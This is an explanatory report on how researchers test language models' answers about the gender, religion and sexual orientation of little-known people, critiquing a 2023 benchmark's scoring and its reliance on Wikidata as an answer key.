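# Gender, religion and sexual orientation in language models' answers about little-known people: telling bias from hallucination

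## What is being tested when a model completes a fact about a little-known person?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Much of that text states facts, so a model can usually finish a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Since 2019, researchers have used unfinished sentences like this to measure how much factual knowledge models have. Some of these tests cover a person's gender, religion or sexual orientation, which count as sensitive attributes because people suffer discrimination over them. A model has probably been trained on almost no text about a little-known person but often answers anyway, so a wrong answer may reflect a stereotype, a lack of information, or both.

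Amina Kowalczyk, a novelist invented for this example, has published two books and received a handful of reviews. A researcher gives a model three prompts: "Amina Kowalczyk's gender is", "Amina Kowalczyk's religion is" and "Amina Kowalczyk's sexual orientation is". The model continues with "female", "Islam" and "heterosexual".

Any of those words could come from memory, if the training text contained a review that called Kowalczyk "she" or an interview about her faith and her marriage. But Amina is a woman's name, common in Muslim families, so a model could produce "female" and "Islam" without having read anything about her. (Kowalczyk is a Polish surname and most Poles are Catholic, so a model that relied on the surname would answer differently.) A name cue is information that a model takes from the form of a name. Some answer will also be likely after "sexual orientation is" whoever the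 subject is, because of the words that usually follow that phrase in the training text. This default is the prompt prior. A name reveals little about sexual orientation, so a model with no memory of Kowalczyk would probably fall back on the prompt prior there.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, make the same point with birthplaces. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorised the fact, or may be relying only on the Swedish-sounding name. If it completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London", the name may play no part, because "London" so often follows "was born in". They re-examined 1,209 correct completions by the 2019 model GPT-2 XL that earlier work had treated as recalled facts. By their tests, 510 probably rested on shortcuts like these, and 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model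 to have plausibly memorised the fact.

### From a stored fact to a blank in a sentence

A knowledge base is a large collection of facts, each stored as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Amina Kowalczyk, religion, Islam). It is also called a knowledge graph, because one can draw the subjects and objects as points and the relations as lines between them. Most of these tests draw on Wikidata, which volunteers edit. To turn a triple into a test question, a researcher writes a template for the relation, such as "[S]'s religion is [O]", fills in the subject and leaves the object blank. The model then supplies the object, called the factual completion, and the researcher checks it against the objects recorded in the knowledge base.

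The method goes back to the LAMA (language model analysis) probe, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built at Facebook and described in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They took 41 relations from Wikidata with up to 1,000 facts each, added about 5,500 facts about births and deaths from Wikipedia, and wrote one template per relation by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", where S is the subject and O the object. Each model then ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the object. Objects had to be single words, so "Islam" would have qualified and "Eastern Orthodoxy" would not.

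The score is precision at k, written P@k; other researchers call much the same thing hit@k. For one fact it equals 1 if the recorded object is among the model's k highest-ranked answers and 0 otherwise, and the score for a whole test is the average:

P@k = (number of facts whose recorded object ranks k-th or higher) ÷ (number of facts)

The choice of k can change whether an answer counts as correct. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, a composer born in Florence, BERT-large, one of Google's early models, ranked Rome first and Florence second, with almost equal probability. It scores 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. Over all the Wikidata facts, BERT-large ranked the recorded object first 32% of the time and among its first ten answers about 60% of the time. Allowing ten guesses out of 21,000 words is still a fairly demanding test of a birthplace. For gender, allowing even two guesses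 tests almost nothing, because a model that lists "male" and "female" for everybody will get nearly full marks.

Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common objects for the relation. It scores 4.6% on birthplaces, against 16.1% for BERT-large, but 22% across the 41 Wikidata relations, about two thirds of BERT-large's figure. BERT-large also did better on objects that its training text mentioned often, but not on subjects mentioned often, which is roughly what one would expect if it often fell back on common answers. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT's lead did not mean it had succeeded "for the right reasons". They nonetheless regarded the scores as a lower bound on knowledge, since a better-worded template might have drawn out more. However, lucky guesses raise the scores without reflecting knowledge.

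LAMA's rule was that a model knows a fact if it completes the sentence correctly. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compare that rule with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and find it too lax. A lucky guess does not count as knowledge under one definition because it is not a belief, and under another because it is not justified. A natural remedy is to ask the question again in different words, since a model can answer "Berlin" to one phrasing of the question about Germany's capital and "Hamburg" to another.

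Checking whether an answer stays the same when the question is reworded catches guesses that waver. It is much less effective at catching guesses based on the person's name, because the name is the same in every rewording. Saynova and colleagues put questions about made-up people to three models. From each model, they collected more than 8,000 prompt-and-answer pairs in which the answer stayed among the model's top three across at least five rewordings. The models could not have memorised anything about these people, since they do not exist. A steady answer about Kowalczyk's religion would therefore not show that the model had been trained on text about her.

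### Who counts as little known

A tester would like to know how often the training text mentions a person, but few developers publish that text, so researchers estimate popularity from other sources. The survey *Machine Knowledge* (2020) lists the usual indicators, including the length of a Wikipedia article, the number of links to it and the number of visits. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) describes PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples, which includes page views for both subject and object. The benchmark in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2023) asks for all three sensitive attributes and uses subjects with at most two links in its graph. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links, article length and several other counts into one score.

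These indicators agree only weakly, so a person who is obscure by one measure may be moderately prominent by another. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares three of them for 35,868 people, places and things, using rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation. Links in the graph correlate at 0.24 with page views and at 0.31 with mentions in a sample of Wikipedia text. Page views and mentions correlate at 0.35. For example, the broadcaster ESPN has at least 15 links in the graph but appears only once in the sampled text.

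Page views look better when researchers compare them with the models themselves. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), page views correlate at 0.70 with the probability that a model assigns to a name, averaged over 22 models. But a model can be familiar with a name without being familiar with the person. The most direct evidence comes from *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026), which counts mentions of people in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) on which the open model OLMo was trained. The researchers took a random sample of people in Wikidata and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. Across all 400, page views and mentions correlate at 0.82, but much of that must come from the difference between the two groups. Among the 200 least-mentioned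 people, the correlation is 0.003. Some drop is normal in such a narrow range, but this is practically zero. Testers can therefore use page views to separate famous people from obscure ones, but not to find out which obscure people the model has read more about.

Popularity is also measured per person, while each test question covers a single fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that prominence raised models' recognition of names much more than their knowledge of dates, apparently because each fact needs mentions of its own. The same is probably true of religion. Thousands of articles about a footballer may never mention the player's religion, whereas the only sentence written about a minor bishop is likely to indicate it.

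### Right and wrong answers, with and without knowledge

Researchers use "hallucination" in at least two senses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it to mean plausible falsehoods, and note that it is also commonly used for output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. *HalluLens* (2025) separates the two senses and uses "factuality" only for correctness against an outside source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that questions a model must answer from memory are hard to place in either category, because researchers generally haven't established that the training text contained the answers. Tests on little-known people have the same problem.

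The simplest course is to use two terms. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. An unfounded attribution is an attribute that the model assigns without knowledge of the person, whether it turns out right or wrong. Crossing what the model knows with what it answers then gives four cases:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows this fact about the person** | Recall | Hallucination despite knowledge |
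| **The model does not know it** | Unfounded attribution that happens to be true | Unfounded attribution and hallucination |

Scoring at k = 1 distinguishes only the columns. If the answer key records Kowalczyk as Muslim, "Islam" earns the same point whether the model remembered an interview or guessed from the name Amina. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found that errors like those in the top right cell, where the model knows the fact but answers wrongly, were prevalent across models and data sets. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, though with little-known people ignorance is usually the more likely explanation.

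A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Right-or-wrong scoring gives abstentions and false answers the same score of zero, which Kalai and colleagues argue rewards guessing. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, avoid this problem by sorting answers into abstentions, hedged answers, and unhedged answers that are correct or wrong. In August 2026 they put 3,000 questions to fourteen models, about invented people and things, obscure facts, recent events and documents with the answer blacked out. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86% of the questions and GPT-4o mini on 28%. The study did not focus on sensitive attributes, but the models varied so widely that scoring only right and wrong answers would miss much of how they differ.

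Bias here means a systematic tendency for guesses or errors to follow a group stereotype or to fall more heavily on one group. Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023), in *Biases in Large Language Models*, use "social bias" for prejudices, stereotypes and discriminatory attitudes against groups of people, to distinguish it from statistical bias. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which presents a pair of bias tests in Spanish and Catalan, counts only negative stereotypes as bias. That is too narrow for this report, because calling someone Muslim or female is not negative. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) makes a more useful distinction between outputs that differ systematically with an attribute and errors that are systematically larger for some inputs.

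The word "systematic" means that no single answer can show bias. Suppose 100 little-known people have names common among Muslims, and half of them are Muslim. A model that answers "Islam" every time gets 50 right and 50 wrong, but its right answers follow the stereotype as closely as its wrong ones. Another model that picks a religion at random, whatever the name, will make more mistakes but show no tendency towards any group. People can disagree about how much to blame the first model, especially if 95 of the 100 were Muslim. Navigli and colleagues concede that useful world knowledge can be hard to separate from harmful stereotype.

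This applies to birthplaces too, to some extent, but the confusion is worse for gender, religion and sexual orientation because they have few common values, so a guess is often right. Kalai and colleagues observe that every person has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, whereas a coin toss between "male" and "female" will be right about half the time. A name often hints at a person's gender, sometimes at their religion and hardly ever at their sexual orientation, so the same score can mean something different for each attribute. Even a correct guess can do harm. Few people mind a model naming their birthplace, but naming a private person's sexual orientation may expose that person to discrimination or violence.

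## How was the 2023 benchmark built, and what does its bias score measure?

In August 2023, Mruthyunjaya and three colleagues at Megagon Labs in California published nine benchmarks to test whether language models could replace knowledge graphs. Most of these test how facts relate to each other. The symmetry benchmark, for instance, checks whether a model that names Bart Simpson as Lisa Simpson's sibling also names Lisa as Bart's. The bias benchmark, which covers gender, religion and sexual orientation together, is the smallest of the nine and has the simplest scoring rule.

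### From Wikipedia to 732 triples

The bias benchmark takes its triples from T-REx, a data set that pairs facts in Wikidata with text from Wikipedia. In *T-REx* (2018), Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues started with the opening passages, or abstracts, of 4.6 million English Wikipedia articles and 144 million triples from a May 2017 copy of Wikidata. Their software searched the abstracts for the things named in the triples. For example, an abstract about David Bowie that contains the word "singer" is paired with the triple (David Bowie, occupation, singer). The finished data set has 11 million triples and 3.09 million abstracts.

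The software applied three matching rules, and crowd workers checked a sample of 2,600 matches. They judged 97.8% correct under the most accurate rule and 88% under the rule that produced the most matches. A bad match means that the text does not state the fact in the triple. It does not make the triple false, because the triple still comes from Wikidata. A sample record on the project's web page, *A Large Scale Alignment of Natural Language with Knowledge Base Triples* (2018), links the fact that Andorra's official language is Catalan to a sentence that only gives the country's name in Catalan.

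Even so, Wikipedia probably contains most of the benchmark's answers, and developers commonly train language models on it. A model that answers correctly about an obscure person could therefore have memorized the answer from a single sentence.

The matching also affects which people are in the data. A gender triple can enter T-REx only if the software finds the gender mentioned in the abstract, and most biographies only use "he" or "she". The people with gender triples are therefore probably unusual in having abstracts that contain a word such as "female" or "transgender". The effect should be stronger for sexual orientation, since abstracts hardly ever mention that somebody is heterosexual. If most of the recorded answers are "gay", "lesbian" or "bisexual", a model that always answers "heterosexual" will do badly on them, even if that answer would be right for most people in the general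 population.

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues extracted the triples for four relations from T-REx: gender (Wikidata property P21), continent (P30), sexual orientation (P91) and religion (P140). They filtered and normalised the objects, presumably so that two names for the same religion would count as one answer, but they do not give their rules for doing so. They then kept only subjects with at most two links in the T-REx graph, which left 732 triples and 524 entities.

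There are more triples than entities, so at least 208 triples must have a subject that already appears in another. If every triple counts as a link, a person whose gender and religion are both in the benchmark has no other link in T-REx, not even an occupation. Such a person may be less obscure than this suggests, because T-REx covers only the facts that the software found in abstracts. Someone with a short abstract could have a long article and plenty of press coverage elsewhere.

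Continent is an odd choice for a bias benchmark because it is an attribute of places, not people. The researchers list it with the other three attributes under "social biases" without explaining why. It could also distort the score considerably. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) found in *BEAR* that the answer to 72% of the continent questions in LAMA, which also come from T-REx, is Antarctica. Many of those questions are about small islands, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island. A limit of two links would tend to keep places like these, so Antarctica may well be the most common continent in the bias benchmark too.

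Mruthyunjaya and colleagues report an average of 183 triples per relation but not the number for each relation. If all four relations had the same number of triples, a model could score 50% by getting every gender and continent right and every religion and sexual orientation wrong.

### Putting the questions to the models

The researchers tested five models: BERT and T5 from Google, RoBERTa from Facebook, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 from OpenAI. They reused LAMA's templates for religion and continent, and wrote their own for gender and sexual orientation because LAMA has none. A program called Parrot then paraphrased each template, and the researchers made further versions by replacing random words with synonyms. BERT, RoBERTa and T5 received every version of each question, while the GPT models received ten chosen at random because their answers depended less on the wording.

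BERT and RoBERTa only had to fill in blanks, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were also told to replace the blank "with the most probable words". That is a poor instruction for a test of bias or hallucination. If GPT-4 has no information about Amina Kowalczyk, the invented novelist, and answers "heterosexual" because most people are, it has followed the instruction. The instruction also doesn't mention the option of answering "I don't know".

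The researchers asked each question in several ways and had to reduce the answers to one. They write that they took "the best prediction" for each list of prompts, but they don't define "best". It could mean the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, or the answer that matched the answer key, in which case one correct answer in ten tries would be enough.

The difference is very large for an attribute with two common values. Imagine a program that answers every question about gender by tossing a fair coin, and suppose that each person in the test is recorded as male or female. If the researchers keep the most probable answer, they mark a single toss, and the program scores about 50%. If any correct answer among ten will do, the program fails only when all ten tosses are wrong:

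P(at least one correct) = 1 − (1/2)^10 = 1 − 1/1,024 ≈ 99.9%

The same rule would help less with longer lists of answers. A program that picked one of the seven continents at random ten times would pick the right one at least once with probability 1 − (6/7)^10, or about 79%.

Real models answer more consistently than coin flips, so these figures are upper limits for guesses of this kind. Suppose a model gives the same gender in all ten wordings for 80 people out of 100, and is right about half of them. For the other 20 people, its answers vary at random. Under the lenient rule, it scores 40 points on the first group and almost 20 on the second, for a total of about 60%, although half its individual answers are wrong. The ten points above 50% come entirely from the people for whom its answers varied. The rule therefore gives credit for uncertain guesses that paraphrasing could otherwise have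 helped to expose.

The paper does not make clear which rule the researchers used. They describe collecting probabilities from GPT-3 but not from GPT-4, so it is unclear how they could have picked GPT-4's most probable answer. But if any correct answer counted, GPT-3 had up to fifty chances per fact when allowed five answers to each of ten prompts, and it still failed on 38% of the facts. That would be surprising for questions with so few plausible answers, unless GPT-3 often gave the right answer in a form that did not match the answer key.

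Later researchers have made better use of paraphrases. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) presents BELIEF, a benchmark that combines the results from several prompts for each fact and also measures how consistent a model's accuracy and predictions are across those prompts. Such a measure would penalize a model for giving ten different answers about the same person.

### The formula and the scores

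For most of the nine benchmarks, the researchers devised a formula that combines several triples. The formula for bias is much shorter:

bias metric = res

Here res is the mark for one triple, 1 or 0, and the benchmark's score is the average of these marks, so the "bias metric" is LAMA's P@1 under a different name. A high score is good. GPT-4's "bias" score of 54.10 means that 54% of its answers matched the answer key, not that 54% were biased. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues mark triples one at a time for bias, although they argue elsewhere in the paper that this way of marking exaggerates how well models have captured the structure of a knowledge graph.

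Their results, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | One answer allowed | Three answers | Five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa | 0.00 | 0.82 | 4.51 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 12.02 | 28.55 |
| GPT-3 | 34.02 | 51.78 | 62.02 |
| GPT-4 | 54.10 | not reported | not reported |

With one answer allowed, these percentages correspond to 2 correct triples out of 732 for T5, 249 for GPT-3 and 396 for GPT-4. All five models are long out of date, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the same scoring problems would arise with a model from 2026.

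With five answers allowed, BERT failed on all 732 triples, even though it scored between 8% and 50% on seven of the other eight benchmarks under the same allowance. Answers in the wrong form, such as "heterosexual" where the answer key has "heterosexuality", are a more likely explanation than ignorance. A model that knew nothing about anyone could answer "male" every time and still be right about every man in the benchmark.

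The wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's score on LAMA. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that BERT completed only 0.6% of LAMA's religion facts correctly with the original template, but 59.8% with a set of reworded prompts from earlier research. The model and the facts were the same both times, so the low score cannot have measured what BERT had learned, let alone how prejudiced it was.

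The higher score is not good evidence of knowledge either. A program that always gave the most common religion would score 53.7% on the same facts, and one that always answered "Antarctica" would score 72.3% on LAMA's continent facts. Zhong and colleagues replaced everything BERT had learned with random numbers, then searched for an input that would make it answer correctly. The input they found made it give the most common religion every time, so it also scored 53.7%. The bias benchmark contains a different selection of facts, so one cannot subtract these figures directly from GPT-4's 54.10%. But Mruthyunjaya and colleagues report no such baseline for their benchmark, so we cannot tell how much of GPT-4's score required any information about the subjects.

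Much of GPT-4's score on the bias benchmark seems to have come from guessing rather than knowledge. That score was its highest on any of the nine benchmarks, but it scored only 23.10% on one that asks for 20 facts about each of a set of the graph's best-connected subjects. GPT-3 likewise scored 34.02% on the bias benchmark's obscure subjects and 12.50% on the well-connected ones. It is very unlikely that both models knew more about obscure subjects than about prominent ones. The benchmarks ask about different relations, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the likely explanation is that gender and continent are much easier to guess than most facts about a prominent subject.

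Allowing several answers makes guessing even easier, and not only for gender, since five answers cover most of the continents. GPT-3's rise from 34.02% to 62.02% is therefore weak evidence of additional knowledge. It may just have listed more of the possible values.

Wiland and colleagues designed their benchmark to avoid several of these problems. For each fact, they write one complete sentence per possible answer and check whether the model assigns the highest probability to the true one. For Kowalczyk, this would include comparing "Amina Kowalczyk's religion is Islam" with "Amina Kowalczyk's religion is Eastern Orthodoxy". The model doesn't have to produce the right wording itself, and answers can be any length. They also select facts so that every answer to a relation occurs equally often, which removes the advantage of always giving the most common answer. They count only the top-ranked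 answer because the list of options is short.

However, this method would not turn the 2023 test into a measure of bias. Wiland and colleagues remove subjects whose names contain the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for a question about its manufacturer, but a check for matching words would not remove a subject named "Amina", which hints at the answer "Islam". They also prefer well-known subjects. Their method always produces a top-ranked answer, so a model cannot abstain.

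### Did alignment training make the GPT models less biased?

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues interpret the gap between the older models and the GPT models as progress in handling bias. They conjecture that it comes from alignment techniques, which they describe as aimed at reducing social bias. These techniques train a model further to bring its behaviour closer to what people want. They cite Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, in support.

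That paper describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked models' answers, and OpenAI trained the model on both. The results do not support the conjecture very well. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Winogender tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model gives a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version.

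Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed instructions more reliably. It also made up information in fewer outputs, 21% rather than 41%, on tasks where the answer had to come from a text supplied by the user. Better instruction-following could have raised the bias score without any change in bias. The version of GPT-3 in the 2023 study had been through this kind of training, so when told to fill a blank with probable words, it was more likely to produce a single suitable word. BERT, which had no such training, might well fill the blank with something that was not a religion or a gender.

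The GPT models were also much larger than the older ones and were trained on far more text. Isolating the effect of alignment would require asking one model the same questions before and after alignment training, which Mruthyunjaya and colleagues did not do. Their conjecture could be right, but their scores give no particular reason to believe it.

There is even some reason to expect the opposite. If alignment training made a model more careful about sensitive attributes, the model might decline to state a stranger's sexual orientation. Declining earns no points, so the model would score lower and, on the researchers' interpretation, look more biased. A model can also gain points by relying more on stereotypes. Zhong and colleagues warn that tuning a statistical model to predict facts is "likely to devolve into stereotype-learning", as the model picks up connections between names and answers.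 A model that learned to answer "Islam" for everyone named Amina would probably improve its score on religion.

Detecting bias requires looking at the pattern of the answers, because accuracy alone cannot show it. GPT-4 failed on 336 triples. It might have misidentified women as men more often than the reverse, or described members of small religions as Christians, or made mistakes in no particular direction. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues compare some results by relation, but they do not compare women with men or one religion with another, or report which wrong answers the models gave.

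### Did the benchmark measure hallucination?

The researchers write that, besides bias, they wanted to measure how much models hallucinate when asked about sensitive attributes. This would explain why they chose obscure subjects.

GPT-4's 336 failures (45.90% of the total) could include false statements, correct answers in a form that did not match the key, and refusals to answer. Only the false statements are hallucinations, and the researchers do not count them separately. Some of the 396 successes may be recalled facts and others lucky guesses. If the answer key is accurate, 45.90% is therefore at best an upper limit on GPT-4's hallucination rate, and it does not show how many attributes GPT-4 assigned without any knowledge of the person.

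The scoring also favours models that hallucinate over models that abstain. Suppose two models can each correctly recall the religion of 20 people out of 100. The first answers only for those 20 and abstains on the rest, so it scores 20% and makes no false statements. The second also guesses for the other 80 and gets 34 right, so it scores 54% despite making 46 false statements.

A comparison with famous people might have shown whether obscurity made any difference. For some of the other benchmarks, Mruthyunjaya and colleagues plotted the popularity of all the subjects against that of the subjects GPT-4 got right. Correct answers tended to involve subjects with at least a certain minimum of popularity, but above that level more popularity did not help much. The researchers left out of this analysis every benchmark whose subjects they had already selected by popularity, including the bias benchmark,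 so there is no figure for how GPT-4 would have done on the gender or religion of well-known people.

Anyone with the 732 triples and the models' answers could calculate several of the missing figures, including the score for always giving the most common answer and the error rates for women and men. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues promised to release their code and benchmarks, but their paper does not link to them. In June 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed the paper only as a preprint, and there is no obvious sign of a later version or a follow-up study.

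## Can a knowledge base serve as the answer key?

Every score in the 2023 benchmark depends on what volunteers and their programs had entered in Wikidata by May 2017, the date of the copy used to build T-REx. If an entry is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point. In June 2018, one user's script wrongly recorded in Wikidata that the comic-book writer Stan Lee had died. Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased, or is it the data*, think this is probably why Google's and Apple's assistants reported his death for several days.

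People soon notice a mistake like that about a celebrity. For little-known people, how the entries were made matters more, and this differs a great deal between gender, sexual orientation and religion.

### Gender entries often began as guesses from names

Wikidata has had a property for gender since February 2013. *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata* (Metilli and Paolini, 2023) traces its history. The property at first allowed four values: male, female, intersex and unknown. In December 2013, editors merged sex and gender into one property called "sex or gender", so "female" can refer to either. By December 2021, the rules allowed 40 values, including "non-binary", "agender" and "two-spirit", and one person could have several. Wikidata flags values outside the list as possible errors but does not block them.

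Bots, which are programs that edit automatically, added most of the early entries. In the first two years, at least seven of them assigned a gender to millions of people. Some copied library databases or relied on Wikipedia categories such as "Women physicists". Others inferred gender from first names, recording everyone called Alice as a woman, or counted the pronouns in a person's Wikipedia article. By June 2015, 93.8% of the people in Wikidata had a gender entry.

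Gender entries guessed from names are a problem for a test of what models know about obscure people. Suppose a bot entered "female" for Amina Kowalczyk because Amina is a woman's name. A model with no information about Kowalczyk would make the same guess, and the benchmark would count it as correct even if Kowalczyk were a man. The problem is probably worst for the least-known people, because fewer editors look at their entries.

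Most guesses of this kind are right, and volunteers have corrected some of the wrong ones. But Metilli and Paolini think a significant number of errors probably remain. In a later conference abstract, *Do you care about my gender?*, Metilli, Melis and colleagues (2024) report that Wikidata had added gender data for more than nine million people in ten years, and that editors were still reviewing it.

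In April 2022, Wikidata contained about 5.7 million men and 1.8 million women. It recorded 1,089 of the women as trans women and 282 of the men as trans men. It listed another 585 people as non-binary, about 8 per 100,000, compared with an estimated 360 per 100,000 among American adults. Part of the gap exists because Wikidata includes historical people, and editors can rarely establish that somebody born in 1750 was non-binary. A random sample of 10,000 people from Wikidata would contain fewer than one non-binary person on average, so a tester who wants to know how models treat non-binary people has to select them deliberately.

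If the answer key lists a trans woman as "transgender female" and the model answers "female", exact matching marks the answer wrong, even though Wikidata now classes trans women as women. Between 2014 and 2016 it did not, so a search for all the women in Wikidata would have missed everyone recorded as a trans woman.

### Sexual orientation has a stricter rule and many blanks

Wikidata editors may enter a person's sexual orientation only if the person has "stated it themselves, unambiguously", or if historians widely agree on it after the person's death. *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* explains that this rule is meant to prevent outing and speculation. The rule also affects whose orientation is recorded, because heterosexual people rarely announce theirs. The essay cites earlier research that found them heavily under-represented among people with a recorded orientation. *The Lifecycle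 of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of research on social bias in knowledge graphs, describes the general pattern as reporting bias, in which people tend to mention what seems out of the ordinary. For example, hardly anyone writes that a banana is yellow.

The people with recorded orientations are therefore a poor guide to the population, and filling the blanks with "heterosexual" would also be a mistake. The essay tests how complete the records are using the LGBTQ Religious Archives Network, an online archive with more than 650 profiles of leaders in LGBTQ religious movements. About two thirds of these people had no Wikidata page. Among those who did, excluding the allies the archive also profiles, only about a fifth had an entry for a queer gender or orientation, even though the archive already lists them publicly as queer. Indirect signs, such as a same-sex spouse or the occupation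 "LGBT rights activist", appeared on 35.9% of all the pages. The archive covers an unusual group, and Wikidata's coverage might well be more complete for, say, actors.

Walt Whitman has one of the most complete Wikidata pages of anyone on the list, but it gives no sexual orientation because scholars have not settled the question. When the essay's author asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to write an orientation entry for Whitman, it wrote "homosexuality". A benchmark built from Wikidata would never catch an answer like this, because it only asks about people whose orientation is recorded. It therefore leaves out the disputed cases, where a model ought to express uncertainty.

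Enforcement of the rule has varied. In May 2020, a bot deleted a large number of orientation entries, apparently because they lacked sources. Volunteers set out to restore those they could document, using a Wikimedia Phabricator task, *Wikidata: revert the erasure of P91*. One of them mentioned a similar deletion from 2016. Another objected to a draft guideline under which marrying someone of the same gender would not be enough evidence of orientation. The work was still unfinished a year later, according to a second Phabricator task.

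T-REx was created between those two deletions, so some of the orientation triples in the 2023 benchmark may be entries that Wikidata no longer accepts. Anyone with the list could check it against a current copy of Wikidata in an afternoon.

### Religion is mostly missing, and triples drop the dates

Radstok and colleagues counted 9.03 million people in a copy of Wikidata from March 2021. Of these, 78% had a gender entry. The share was higher in 2015, and perhaps fell because users had since imported many researchers from lists of scientific papers. More than 97% of people had no religion entry, so at most about 270,000 had one. Published totals for sexual orientation are harder to find, but the number must be small because of the evidence rule.

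A missing religion entry in Wikidata does not mean that the person has no religion. Even among the religious leaders in the LGBTQ archive who have a Wikidata page, only 38.6% have a religion entry. Counting clues such as the occupation "priest" or a seminary degree raises the figure to 62.3%. Who gets an entry probably depends on whether religion is part of their public role or whether somebody happened to import a suitable list.

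Wikidata also seems to apply a looser standard of evidence to religion than to sexual orientation. It generally asks for a source for every statement, but only for orientation does it require an unambiguous statement from the person. Whitman's religious views are as disputed as his sexuality, but his page has a religion entry.

Suppose Amina Kowalczyk grew up Catholic, converted to Islam at thirty and no longer practises. Wikidata can store both religions with start and end dates. A plain triple cannot store dates, so a tester who expects one answer has to choose between (Amina Kowalczyk, religion, Catholicism) and (Amina Kowalczyk, religion, Islam). The model's answer could then be marked wrong even though it was true for part of her life.

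An entry also doesn't show whether "religion" refers to belief, practice or family background. An editor who knows only that somebody's parents were Muslim may well enter "Islam", which is much the same inference that a tester would criticise in a model.

### Is the data biased, or the model?

Researchers have also studied models trained directly on a knowledge base. Such a model represents each person, relation and value by a list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts the numbers so that true triples get high scores. In TransE, one of the simplest designs, adding a person's numbers to those for "occupation" should give a result close to the numbers for that person's occupation. The model can then suggest facts that the knowledge base lacks, which makes it convenient for studying stereotypes.

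Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, devised a test for this. They took a person's embedding and shifted it slightly, so that the model scored the person as more likely to be male and less likely to be female. Then they checked how the score for each profession changed, and averaged over everyone in the graph:

bias of a profession = average of (score after the shift − score before the shift)

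In Wikidata, the shift towards "male" raised the scores for "banker" and "engineer", while the opposite shift raised those for "nurse" and "homekeeper". Fisher and colleagues found similar patterns in Freebase, another large knowledge base, and for religion, ethnicity and nationality.

They attribute the bias mainly to unequal numbers in the data. For example, Wikidata had 6,664 male bankers and 280 female ones. But the counts do not explain every result. The imbalance was greater among priests, at 21,781 men to 270 women, yet the model associated "banker" with men more strongly than "priest" (0.121 against 0.089). It also associated publishing with Jewish people rather than African Americans, although Wikidata had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. Wikidata labelled far more people as African American than as Jewish, so the 16 Jewish publishers were a larger share of their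 group, which may explain the second result.

Radstok and colleagues attribute the bias to the data. In their results, women make up 13.4% of the politicians in the data, but 20 of the 100 people whom TransE ranked as most likely to be politicians. Women were slightly over-represented in most of the other occupations too. These results contradict their introduction, where they write that politicians in one Wikidata subset are 80% male and that a model trained on it ranks men higher still. The experiment is therefore not evidence that models exaggerate the bias in a knowledge base, though Kraft and Usbeck cite another study that did find this.

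In the next step of the experiment, Radstok and colleagues added women to the subset until the most common occupations were closer to balanced. The share of women among footballers, for instance, rose from 0.9% to 49.5%. After retraining, 91 of TransE's top-ranked footballers were women and 8 were men. DistMult, a different model trained on the same data, ranked 50 of each at the top. Since only the model differed, the choice of model must matter as well as the data.

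Kraft and Usbeck describe a comparable result for software that extracts facts from text. Gaut and colleagues (2020) built a data set, WikiGenderBias, from Wikipedia sentences and used it to test a program that identifies relations between people. The program recognised marriages more reliably when the sentence was about a man. A shortage of examples about women cannot explain this, because the data set had more women than men with a recorded spouse.

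In their survey of 18 papers, Kraft and Usbeck find that bias can enter at every stage, through the volunteers who write the entries, the rules about what they may record, and the software that extracts or learns from the facts. The volunteers are not a cross-section of society. In a 2021 survey of Wikidata's editors, 75% were men and 16% were women.

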